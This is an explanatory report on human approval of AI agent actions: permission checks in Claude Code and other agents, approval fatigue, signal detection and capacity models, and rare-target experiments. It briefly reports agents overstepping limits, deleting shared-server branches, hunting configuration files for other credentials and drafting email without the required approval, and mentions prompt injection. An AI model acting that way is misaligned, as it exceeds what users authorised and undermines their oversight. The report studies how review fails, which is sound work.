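# Human approval of AI agent actions: alert fatigue, allowlists and the limits of review

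## How an agent asks for approval

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. A wrong action can destroy data or send it to the wrong place, so many agents make an approval request before certain actions. The request shows a person one proposed action, and the agent waits until that person allows or refuses it. This person, the reviewer, is usually the user who set the task. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calls these messages "runtime permission requests". The agent chooses its commands as it works, so the user cannot settle every permission beforehand.

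Approval requests give a person a weaker veto over important actions in practice than in theory. Nearly all requests are for harmless actions, one task can produce dozens of them, and a reviewer who has approved forty may not read the next one. This decline in attention as requests accumulate is called approval fatigue. Many actions also run without any request because the user or the agent's maker has exempted them.

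### The path of one action

In an invented example based on the steps in Anthropic's documentation, a developer opens Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent, and types "the date test is failing, fix it". The session runs in Manual mode, so the software asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network.

The agent first searches the project for the test and reads the relevant file. No approval request appears, because Claude Code treats a fixed set of commands as read-only and lets them run. Then the agent proposes a change to the source code. The software shows the change and waits, and the developer allows it. Next the agent proposes `npm test`, the command that runs the project's tests. The developer sees a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command, and four possible answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands of this form;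 yes, and switch to auto mode; and no.

If the user picks the second answer, Claude Code runs the tests and saves a rule in a settings file. From then on, any command that begins with `npm test` runs without a request, in this session and in later ones in the same project. This is a standing permission, a user's rule that allows, blocks or requires approval for a class of future actions. The allowlist is the list of operations that run without an approval request, and it consists of the user's allow rules and the maker's built-in exemptions.

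The developer sees little of the machinery that decides which actions produce a request. Anthropic sets it out for programmers who build their own agents on the same software. Each proposed action meets up to six checks, in this order:

1. Hooks, which are small programs that the user or an organisation attaches to the agent. A hook can refuse the action. If it allows the action, the deny and ask rules still apply.
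2. Deny rules. A match blocks the action, and nobody receives a request.
3. Ask rules. A match sends the action on for confirmation, even where another rule would allow it.
4. The permission mode, a general setting for the session. One mode lets the agent edit files in the project freely. Another, which Anthropic recommends only for isolated environments, approves almost everything.
5. Allow rules and built-in exemptions. A match lets the action run.
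6. For whatever remains, a function that the programmer supplies, which can put the question to a person.

Because of this order, a rule that refuses every command to Amazon's cloud service also blocks the harmless listing of files, even if a narrower rule allows it. Step 5 is a fast path that lets allowlisted operations skip review, and Anthropic warns programmers that any safety check they place in step 6 will never run on actions approved earlier. Other makers choose a different order. Docker's agent software, according to the *Permissions* section of its manual, applies allow rules before ask rules. A command that matches both an allow rule and an ask rule would therefore run there but pause in Claude Code.

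Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a general pattern: refuse dangerous actions, allow trivial ones, and send the rest to a person. They sort actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they do if they are wrong. The hard part is the sorting, because rules that are too coarse hold up safe actions and rules that are too fine become a burden to maintain.

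In auto mode, a second model allows or blocks the remaining actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's commentary or the results of earlier actions. When it blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that auto mode would be the default for individual and team subscribers from 14 August, and Anthropic has since made it the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. A developer who keeps the defaults today would probably never see the question about `npm test`.

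A sandbox is a restricted environment that fixes which files and network addresses a program can reach, even for actions that have been approved. Teaching slides from UT Austin summarize the sandbox with the question "What can it touch?" and approval with "When must it ask?" Each can partly substitute for the other. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a mode that runs without approval requests, which Huang and Zhou argue is tolerable because the sandbox limits the damage. But the sandbox also makes the agent less capable. For example, an agent without network access cannot download a library it needs.

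### What the check is meant to catch

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action.

The first is overeagerness, where the agent works towards the user's goal but takes a step the user would not have approved. In a case adapted from the company's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old parallel versions of the code. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only the copies on one machine. In another case, an agent's login failed, and it began searching configuration files for other credentials.

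In an honest mistake, by contrast, the agent has the facts wrong. For example, it treats a shared database as a test copy, or another person's branch as its own. The third cause is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page, a file or a tool's output, and the agent follows them instead of the user's. The last is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice, though it tests every model it releases for misalignment. The company tuned its automated reviewer for overeagerness and honest mistakes because those were the cases it had on record.

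Both of those are examples of overreach, meaning an action that goes beyond what the user's task authorised. Neither looks like an attack. Deleting a branch is an everyday operation, and the command is the same whether or not the user wanted it. As Salerno and colleagues point out, a reviewer therefore has to judge both what the operation will do and whether it fits the task.

People are well placed to judge whether an action matches what they meant. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) base much of their case for human approval on this in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*. An instruction such as "fix this bug" leaves out things that only the user knows, and a more capable model cannot recover that missing information from the instruction.

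The first judgement is harder, and the request often contains little information that helps. A command to cancel a computing job shows the job's name but may not show whose job it is. If an instruction injected through a web page prompted the command, the reviewer may see the command but not the page. The human reviewer also reads the agent's own description, such as "Run the test suite", directly above the command. Anthropic removes these descriptions, along with the rest of the agent's prose, from what its automated reviewer receives, so that the agent cannot talk that reviewer into a bad decision.

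### Choices in the design of a request

Wang and colleagues examined 59 research papers, 21 agent products and 26 security add-ons as they stood in April 2026. Fifteen of the products had some form of approval while the agent runs, compared with five papers and four add-ons, so researchers had studied the industry's most familiar safeguard rather little. For each system, they recorded the following choices and any method it used to reduce the number of requests.

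| Design choice | Options that Wang and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| What the reviewer approves | A single command or call; a bundle of related actions; a whole plan; a change to a file; a wider permission for the agent |
| Granularity: how much one answer covers | One command; one call to a tool; a plan or checkpoint; a whole session; an amount that varies with estimated risk |
| What triggers the request | Every action; an attempt to leave the sandbox; estimated risk above a threshold; a match with a known dangerous pattern; a user's rule; low confidence on the agent's part |
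| Which answers are available | Allow or refuse; the same with a memory for next time; allow, edit or refuse; graded levels such as warn or demand extra authentication; approval with comments |
| What the reviewer sees | A bare question; the raw command; the command with an explanation of the risk; a before-and-after comparison of a file; an outline of a plan; a summary that opens into detail |

These choices conflict. Devin, a coding agent from the company Cognition, asks the user to approve a plan at the start and the finished code at the end. This replaces a long run of small decisions with two larger ones that a person can think through. But the plan does not list individual commands, so a heading like "tidy the repository" would have hidden the deletion on the shared server. Approving each command separately shows the user every command, but the number of requests overwhelms them.

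The most common approval prompt in products lets the user allow or refuse an action and have the agent remember the choice. This is convenient, but each remembered approval adds to the actions the agent will run without review.

The last row of the table matters most to reviewers. File comparisons and plan outlines give the most information, but they appear in the less common kinds of request. Most requests in daily use are to run a single command, and most of those show only one raw line, so reviewers have the least information for the kind of decision they make most often.

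The counts are approximate because Wang and colleagues worked from public documentation and only part of the coding was done twice. Two researchers independently coded a fifth of the papers and systems, then one coded the rest and the other spot-checked it. Their claim that no deployed system trusted a model alone to decide whether an action was safe is also now dated. Four months after they made it, Anthropic let a model make most such decisions in Claude Code by default, with rules applied first and the user as a fallback.

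In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents, which they tried out in May and June. The commercial agents tended towards one of two extremes: frequent requests, or an automated reviewer that the user could barely see or control. Sometimes an agent that appeared to ask the user was making decisions automatically. Claude's chatbot, for example, created an email draft without asking, even though it was set to "Needs approval".

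### The four outcomes of a decision

Each decision has four possible outcomes. The reviewer can approve a harmless action (a correct approval), refuse a harmful one (a correct refusal), approve a harmful one (a miss), or refuse a harmless one (a false alarm). The miss rate is the share of *harmful* requests that the reviewer approves, and the false alarm rate is the share of *harmless* requests that the reviewer refuses. Prevalence is the share of all requests that are harmful.

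Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 5 of them are harmful, a prevalence of 0.5%. The table compares five hypothetical reviewers who each review all 1,000 requests.

| Reviewer | Correct refusals | Misses | False alarms | Correct approvals | Share approved | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 5 | 0 | 0 | 995 | 99.5% | 0% |
| Careful, somewhat too strict | 5 | 0 | 25 | 970 | 97.0% | 0% |
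| Distracted | 1 | 4 | 29 | 966 | 97.0% | 80% |
| Refuses only the wrong things | 0 | 5 | 30 | 965 | 97.0% | 100% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 5 | 0 | 995 | 100% | 100% |

The three reviewers in the middle each approve 970 requests, but one of them stops every harmful action and another stops none, so the share approved can't be used to tell them apart. The perfect reviewer approves more requests than any of the three.

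The algebra is short. Write *p* for prevalence, *m* for the miss rate and *f* for the false alarm rate. Then

share approved = *p* × *m* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*).

When *p* is 0.005, the first term is at most 0.005. Replacing a reviewer who catches everything with one who catches nothing would therefore raise the share approved by only half a percentage point, and any other variation in that share comes from the false alarm rate. Anthropic has reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of requests. At this prevalence, that figure would put the false alarm rate between 6.5% and 7.0%, but would be consistent with any miss rate from zero to 100%.

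Even that reading depends on refusals being judgements about harm, and often they may not be. In Claude Code, the user can attach a comment to a "no", which the agent receives as the reason before it carries on, so some refusals will only mean "do it another way". Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. Until they do, a log of approvals and refusals mixes safety decisions with ordinary instructions about how to do the task.

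Anthropic later reported that users approved 97% of requests and took this as a sign that many approve by reflex. That may well be true, but the percentage alone cannot establish it, because attentive users would approve about as many if almost all the requests were harmless. Measuring how often users miss harmful requests requires knowing which requests are harmful. In test sessions run by a research firm, Anthropic therefore replaced one ordinary request with a plainly dangerous command, and the firm recorded who approved it.

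## Models of review: rare harm, the reviewer's cut-off and limited capacity

A reviewer may approve a harmful command because they can't tell it from a harmless one, or because they notice something odd but have learned that odd requests nearly always turn out to be fine. A clearer description of the command would help in the first case but may do little in the second. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, measures these two causes separately.

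### Sensitivity and the cut-off

Suppose the reviewer's impression of how suspicious a request looks is a single number, *x*. Harmful requests look more suspicious on average than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap. For example, a command that deletes a folder of temporary files can look more suspicious than one that deletes a colleague's branch. In the simplest version of the theory, the values of *x* in each group follow a bell curve, and both curves have the same width. The sensitivity, *d'*, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The reviewer refuses a request when *x* is above the cut-off, *c*.

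Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, place the zero of the scale midway between the two averages. On that scale,

share of harmful requests refused = Φ(*d'*/2 − *c*)

share of harmless requests refused = Φ(−*d'*/2 − *c*)

where Φ(*z*) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. The upper line gives the catch rate, which is one minus the miss rate, and the lower line gives the false alarm rate. If *z*( ) stands for the inverse of Φ, then

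*d'* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false alarm rate).

The cut-off cancels out in this formula, so an experimenter who knows both rates can calculate how well a person tells the two kinds of request apart, however strict that person is.

In the earlier example, 5 of the 1,000 requests are harmful. A reviewer with a *d'* of 2 and a neutral cut-off of zero catches 84% of the harmful requests, or about four of the five, but also refuses 16% of the harmless ones, causing 158 needless interruptions. Few developers would put up with that for long. If the reviewer becomes more lenient and refuses only 1% of harmless requests, the needless interruptions fall to 10, but the catch rate falls to about 37%. The reviewer can tell harmful from harmless requests as well as before, but someone who looked only at the harmful requests the reviewer missed might conclude that they had stopped paying attention.

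An estimate of *d'* would also make an approval rate more informative. If every refusal is a judgement about harm, a 97% approval rate for the same 1,000 requests would mean a catch rate of about 19% for a *d'* of 1, 53% for a *d'* of 2, and 85% for a *d'* of 3.

### The best cut-off when harm is rare

A reviewer who wants to keep costs down should refuse a request when the expected cost of approving it is higher than the expected cost of refusing it. Let *p* be the prevalence, *M* the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false alarm. An impression of strength *x* is *e*^(*d'x*) times as likely to come from a harmful request as from a harmless one. The reviewer should therefore refuse when

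*p* × *e*^(*d'x*) × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*.

Solving for *x* gives the best cut-off:

*c*\* = (1/*d'*) × ln[ ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (*F*/*M*) ].

When the two errors are equally bad, the last fraction disappears, leaving Maniscalco and colleagues' formula for the cut-off that gives the largest share of correct decisions. The best cut-off is higher when harm is rarer and lower when misses are worse relative to false alarms. In the example, the odds against harm are 199 to 1, so a neutral cut-off is best only if a miss is 199 times as bad as a false alarm.

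The table gives long-run averages for a reviewer with a *d'* of 2.

| Cut-off | Value of *c* | Harmful requests refused (of 5) | Harmless requests refused (of 995) | Share of refusals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 4.2 (84%) | 158 (16%) | 3% |
| Refuses 1% of harmless requests | 1.33 | 1.9 (37%) | 10 (1%) | 16% |
| Best if a miss costs the same as a false alarm | 2.65 | 0.2 (5%) | 0.1 (0.01%) | 65% |
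| Best if a miss costs 50 times as much | 0.69 | 3.1 (62%) | 45 (5%) | 6% |
| Best if a miss costs 1,000 times as much | −0.81 | 4.8 (96%) | 421 (42%) | 1% |

If the two kinds of error count equally, the best policy is to approve practically everything. Someone who approved all 1,000 requests unread would make 5 errors, while the ideal reviewer would make 4.9. We should therefore expect a low catch rate from a competent reviewer who treats the two errors alike, for instance because they are scored on the share of decisions they get right. Maniscalco and colleagues point out that a cut-off is optimal only for a stated goal.

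For many agent actions the ratio must be far above 50. A wrong refusal wastes perhaps a minute, while a deleted production database can set work back by weeks. But at a ratio of 1,000, the reviewer ought to refuse 42% of harmless requests, which makes the agent hardly worth using. Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the reviewer needs a higher *d'*, which depends largely on what the request shows. For most commands, the request shows one raw line.

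The developer also spends the minute it takes to check a request, but if they approve a harmful action, the employer or its customers may be the ones who lose data. A cut-off that is sensible for the developer can then be much too lenient for everyone else, even if the developer is alert and careful.

### How many alerts are true

Computer security met the same arithmetic long before AI agents. An intrusion detection system watches a network's logs and raises an alert when something looks like an attack. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, asked what share of such alerts would be true. By Bayes' theorem,

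share of alerts that are true = *p* × *h* / (*p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

where *p* is the share of events that are attacks, *h* is the share of attacks that raise an alert, and *f* is the share of harmless events that do.

He imagined a small installation with a few tens of workstations that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions. Each intrusion leaves traces in about ten records, so he grouped the records into 100,000 events, two of them hostile. If the detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags only one harmless event in 100,000, it raises two true alerts and one false alert a day, so about two-thirds of alerts are real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, that share falls to 58%. But if it flags one harmless event in 1,000, there are 100 false alerts a day, and only about 2% of alerts are real even with perfect detection. The false alarm rate matters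 more than the detection rate because there are so many more harmless events than hostile ones.

Axelsson also thought that if few alerts were true, the security officer receiving them would quickly learn to ignore them all, even with time to investigate every one. On this view, fatigue doesn't require an unmanageable number of alerts. He knew of no experiments on this in computer security, so he relied on studies of power stations, paper mills and large ships. He took them to suggest that most operators stop trusting a warning device once half its alarms are false. His prediction about the officer was therefore an extrapolation, unlike the arithmetic, which is certain. The base rate has remained low. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites one large operation where about 0.01% of daily alerts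 led back to real attacks.

Whatever triggers an approval request works like Axelsson's detector. If every action triggers one, the share of requests that are harmful equals the prevalence, 0.5% in the example. For half of the requests to deserve a refusal, a trigger that catches all 5 harmful actions could flag only 5 of the 995 harmless ones. An intrusion alert also means that something looks like an attack, whereas an agent often asks for approval only because no rule covers the action. So the user may have had little reason for suspicion even at the start.

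### Review as a limited resource

The calculations so far assume that a reviewer examines the nine-hundredth request as carefully as the first. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) drops that assumption. It compares two guards, programs that decide which of an agent's actions to send to a person. One sends five actions a day and the other sends 500. The second guard nominally provides more human review, but its reviewer may be clicking "approve" out of habit by the time the dangerous action arrives.

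In Turan's model, a reviewer who has reached request number *l* recognises a dangerous action with probability

*r*(*l*) = max(*r*_min, 1 − slope × max(0, *l* − *C*)).

*C* is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests they can review with perfect reliability. After that, reliability falls by a fixed amount with each request (the slope) until it reaches a floor, *r*_min. Turan sets the slope at 0.02 and the floor at 0.2, and tries capacities of 10, 25 and 50. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches everything up to request 25, 60% at request 45, and 20% from request 65 onwards.

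He applied this to 125 actions that a coding agent might take. Fixed rules scored the clear cases for risk, and Anthropic's Haiku model scored the rest from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold ran without review, and the others went to the simulated reviewer. A dangerous action could therefore get through either because it scored below the threshold or because the reviewer approved it. Turan varied the threshold and counted both kinds of failure.

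| Capacity *C* | Share of actions sent to the reviewer at the safest threshold | Dangerous actions let through at that threshold | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every reviewer capacity, asking about every action lets more danger through than asking about 64% to 72% of them. If the reviewer never tired, the same guard would do best to send nearly every action for review, because its risk scores are too poor for it to approve many safely on its own.

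Turan assumed the decline and says the result follows from it, so the table is not evidence about people. He also notes that it is optimistic to assume a fresh reviewer is perfect, so the true losses would be higher. The labels "safe" and "dangerous" are one author's judgements. Turan tested whether reviewers agree on what is risky by having a language model play three personas. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The persona told to be pragmatic called 87 of the actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. People may well disagree in the same way, but these figures don't establish that.

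The mix of actions is also unusual. Turan deliberately chose hard cases, and 83 of the 125, about two-thirds, count as dangerous. With a mix like this, a guard that lets many actions skip review will let some dangerous ones run. In ordinary use, almost all the actions that skip review would be harmless, so the best share to review could be much lower than 64%.

The formula shows the size of the difference for the 1,000 requests. Assume the 5 harmful ones are at random places in the stream and the reviewer has a capacity of 50 and no rest. A reviewer who sees everything misses about 74% of the harmful requests. If a filter cuts the stream to 100 requests and keeps all 5 harmful ones, the reviewer misses about 24%. If the filter loses one of the five, the filter and reviewer together miss about 40%, which is still far less than 74%. Filtering would do worse than reviewing everything only if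 the filter lost more than two-thirds of the harmful requests.

These numbers depend on the assumed slope and floor, but they show that the argument for asking the reviewer less often holds only if the guard's scores track risk. In Turan's model, if the scores were random, sending more actions to the reviewer would always catch more harm, because even an exhausted reviewer catches one dangerous action in five.

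### Where the capacity model comes from

Turan credits the main ideas to earlier research on learning to defer, a branch of machine learning in which a system decides whether a model or a person should handle each case. Most of that research assumed the person was equally reliable all day.

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, replaced this constant with a curve. Their system, FALCON, works with a simulated expert who classifies images. The expert's accuracy improves during a short warm-up, then declines along an S-shaped curve towards a floor. In one example, it starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and falls towards 70%. In a session of 200 images, that expert would peak after 10 and be halfway to the floor by the 75th. Only images the expert handles add to the workload, and the expert doesn't recover until the next session.

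FALCON learned when to pass an image to a human expert, based on the image and the expert's workload so far. It was more accurate than methods that assumed the expert's performance stayed constant, however the work was divided between model and expert. The test experts' fatigue followed the same family of curves that FALCON was trained on, so the comparison shows how much a system gains from accounting for fatigue only if real fatigue has that shape.

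*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) assigns fraud cases to a team of analysts when a missed fraud and a false accusation have different costs and each analyst can take only so many cases. Its method, DeCCaF, uses past decisions to estimate how likely each analyst is to be right about a given case. It then searches for the lowest-cost assignment of the whole batch that keeps every analyst within their limit. In tests with nine synthetic analysts, it cut the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods. The model limits how many cases each analyst takes, but it assumes that they review the last case of the day as attentively as the first.

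Turan combined FALCON's tiring expert with DeCCaF's limited capacity and unequal weighting of errors, but changed the mistakes a tired person makes. FALCON's expert chooses any of the wrong labels with equal probability, while Turan's reviewer errs only by approving actions it should refuse. That fits the worry about reflexive clicking, but it is a further assumption, since a tired reviewer might also misread harmless commands and refuse more of them.

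### Three explanations for a high miss rate

These models support different explanations of why a reviewer who has seen many harmless requests approves a harmful one. The reviewer may be applying a rational cut-off, having correctly judged that close reading isn't worth the effort. Their attention may be exhausted, as in the models of Turan and of Zhang and colleagues. Or they may have learned to approve requests before reading them, which is close to what Axelsson expected of his security officer.

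The rational account can explain a lack of reading as well as a lenient cut-off. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who decides how long to check an AI system's draft. If the draft contains a defect, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is 1 − *e*^(−*V*/*κ*), where *κ* is the average time it takes to find one. Checking pays only when the believed error rate *q* is above a threshold,

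*q*† = *κ* / (cost of a missed defect − cost of repairing a found one),

with costs in minutes. Above the threshold, the best checking time is *κ* × ln(*q*/*q*†). In Lijo's example, a defect takes 5 minutes to find and 10 to repair, and costs 600 if missed. The threshold is then 0.85%. At a prevalence of 0.5%, a worker with those costs should not check at all.

A single command is quicker to check than a draft. Suppose a reviewer needs half a minute on average to spot a harmful command, refusing it takes no time, and a miss is still as bad as losing 600 minutes. The threshold falls to 0.08%, and the reviewer should spend about 54 seconds on each request. Reviewing 1,000 requests would then take 15 hours, and the reviewer would still miss about one harmful request in six. If the reviewer believed harm was ten times rarer than it is, they would not read any of the requests.

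Lijo tested the effect of such a mistaken belief, but only on an AI reviewer that checked nine figures in each brief against company filings. When he told it that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. He states that the result is not direct evidence about people.

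The three accounts predict different effects from the same remedy.

| Explanation | What has changed in the reviewer | What should help | What should do little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cut-off | How much suspicion or checking they think is worthwhile | Making misses costlier to the reviewer; correcting a mistaken belief about prevalence; making checks quicker | A rest; a new reviewer with the same information and costs |
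| Exhausted attention | How well they can tell harmful from harmless late in a long run | Breaks; shorter sessions; sharing the requests among several people | A reminder that misses are costly |
| Learned habit | Whether they read before they answer | Occasional test requests with feedback; a different look or a different required response for risky actions | A night's rest, if the same harmless requests return in the morning |

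Filtering out harmless requests should help under all three explanations. It raises the share of requests that are harmful, which makes closer checking worthwhile, and it lightens the load and breaks up the long run of harmless requests that builds the habit. So if users catch more harm after a company cuts the number of requests, the improvement won't show which explanation was right. Rotating reviewers is more informative, because it should relieve exhaustion and interrupt a habit but leave a rational cut-off unchanged. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotation against fatigue, and also proposes watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Shorter reviews would be a useful warning, but a rational reviewer who had come to trust the agent would also spend less time on each request.

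In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and comments on particular lines of code became rarer as reviewers gained experience. Yu and colleagues considered growing trust, growing workload and habit as explanations, and favoured habit under a growing workload. They argued that reviewers who had merely come to trust the agents would have approved more but inspected the code just as closely.

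Lijo's model gives a reason to doubt that step, since a rational worker who believes errors have become rarer will also check less. A reviewer who approves a change also has less to comment on than one who wants it altered, so more approvals would tend to come with fewer comments anyway. More approval was the correct response if the agents' code had improved, which Yu and colleagues acknowledge they did not measure directly.

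Even a log that marked every harmful request would not be enough to determine why a reviewer missed some of them. A reviewer with a *d'* of 2 and a neutral cut-off who reads only 30% of requests and approves the rest unread would catch 25% of harmful requests and refuse 5% of harmless ones. Calculating *d'* from those rates gives about 1, half the true value, even though the reviewer judges the requests they read as well as ever. An experimenter would have to vary the length of the session and the run of harmless requests separately to distinguish habit from exhaustion. They would also have to vary the reviewer's penalty for a miss to distinguish either from a rational cut-off.

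## Experiments on rare targets, long watches and repeated warnings

Psychologists have long planted rare items in experiments with pictures, X-rays and brief signals to count how many of them people miss. None of the experiments below involved an AI agent, so their relevance depends on how closely their tasks resemble answering an approval request.

### Rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005) reports an experiment in which people searched cluttered pictures for a tool. Each picture stayed on the screen until they answered. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect.

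The experiment shows that people miss rare things even when they know exactly what they are looking for. As in the experiment, an approval request waits for an answer, and harmful requests are rare. But participants were looking for tools, which anyone can recognise, whereas a command to delete a branch is harmful only if the user wanted to keep the branch.

Harmful agent actions may be much rarer than one in a hundred. The closest evidence on targets that rare comes from a phone game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Thirty of the 78 kinds were that rare. The data came from ordinary play rather than a controlled experiment, and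 players may have missed the rarest items partly because they had so little practice with them.

Stephen Mitroff, one of the researchers, drew a comparison with mammograms. About one in a hundred may show cancer, but any particular sign of cancer can be ten times rarer. The same could be true of harmful requests from agents. If 5 requests in 1,000 are harmful, each in a different way, a reviewer sees each kind of harm only once.

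### Professionals

Professionals also miss rare targets. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the ordinary screening work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising a planted case. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where the prevalence was 50%.

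The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Most of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were not especially hard to spot. Seven were found by all six laboratory readers, and each of the other eight was found by at least one. The radiologists also flagged fewer healthy cases in the clinic (20%, compared with 27% in the laboratory), although that difference could be due to chance.

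Applying the formulas of signal detection theory to those rates gives a *d'* of about 1.8 in the laboratory and 1.4 in the clinic, and a cut-off that rises from −0.28 to 0.16. If only the cut-off had moved, the miss rate at a 20% false alarm rate would have been about 17%. The observed miss rate was 30%, which suggests that the radiologists were also worse at telling cancers from healthy cases in the clinic. These estimates are imprecise because they are based on only 50 cancers and 50 healthy cases.

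The radiologists' cut-off also rose much less than an ideal reviewer's would. If the relative seriousness of the two errors stays the same, a drop in prevalence from 50% to 1% should raise the best cut-off by about 2.6 for someone with a *d'* of 1.8. The radiologists raised theirs by about 0.4. One possible reason is that a missed cancer had no consequences in the laboratory, while in the clinic they believed they were reading a real patient's scan.

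The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic, so lack of effort is unlikely to explain the gap. Interruptions or hurry could still explain part of it. The researchers could not run a comparison in which only prevalence differed, because radiologists would notice at once if half their screening patients had cancer, and a laboratory session at 1% would need thousands of healthy scans.

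This experiment has the most realistic setting of them all, because experts were doing their own work and didn't know it included rare test items. Anthropic's test with a planted dangerous command has the same basic design. However, a radiologist's whole task is to look for disease, while a developer who answers approval requests is trying to get something else done, and each refusal delays it.

Airport staff showed a similar pattern in Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues' *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (2013). According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the screeners searched five sets of X-rayed bags for guns, knives and bombs. Threats were rare in every set except the fourth. The screeners detected threats better in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, where threats were rare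 again. Detection therefore depended on recent experience as well as current prevalence.

However, a 2003 laboratory study of radiology by David Gur and colleagues found no significant effect of prevalence on how accurately readers detected disease. Evans and colleagues point out that the team's measure of accuracy does not depend on where readers set their cut-off. Gur's team reanalysed the data in 2008 and found that readers' confidence ratings had shifted with prevalence, as expected if their cut-offs had moved.

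### Cut-off, early quitting or a slip of the finger

Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, separated two of the possible reasons people miss rare targets, using a simulated baggage search. They varied prevalence in a smooth wave over 1,000 trials. As targets became rarer, people needed more evidence before they reported one, and they answered "no target" sooner. Neither *d'* nor the time people took to report a target changed with prevalence.

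In another experiment, 98% of the bags contained a target, and the errors reversed. People raised more false alarms and became very slow to answer "no target". Tiredness or boredom alone would be hard-pressed to explain this, since either should also have affected people who saw targets in almost every bag.

Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that prevalence changes both the cut-off and the quitting threshold, which is how long a person searches before giving up. Eye-tracking research supports the distinction. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people look directly at fewer objects and are more likely to dismiss a target they do look at.

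How much each setting matters for an approval request would depend on the request's length. A single short command leaves little to search, so the cut-off would matter most. With a change to 400 lines of code, the user might stop reading before reaching the harmful line.

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff proposed a third explanation. After hundreds of "no target" answers, people may press the usual key before they can stop themselves. Fleck and Mitroff asked 20 young adults to search for tools among toys, clothes, birds and fruit. Half could press a key during the next trial to reverse their last answer. Nobody received feedback.

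The table gives their results. The two columns just before the corrections were calculated for this report from the miss and false alarm rates of the group that could not correct its answers.

| Pictures with a tool | Missed, no correction possible | False alarms in that group | *d'* | Cut-off | Missed by the other group before corrections | Missed after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
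| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.59 | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 0.99 | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.37 | 27% | 10% |

When people could correct themselves, they caught well over half of their misses at 2% prevalence. In those trials they had seen the tool but pressed the wrong key. The group without a correction key slowed down after missing a rare target, by an average of 161 milliseconds compared with the trials just before it, which suggests that they also sometimes noticed the mistake. The rates alone don't show these errors and fit a moved cut-off, because *d'* stays the same while the cut-off rises.

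Fleck and Mitroff had too little data to support their conclusion that prevalence has no effect on misses when people can correct their responses. After corrections, people still missed 10% of targets at low prevalence and 4% at high prevalence, and groups of ten are too small to rule out a real difference of that size. In harder searches, low prevalence can still increase errors even when people have to slow down and can correct themselves.

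Slower answers don't generally seem to be enough to stop people from missing rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe's group to reduce these misses, including forced delays and searching in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. If hasty key presses caused most misses, the forced delays should have helped more.

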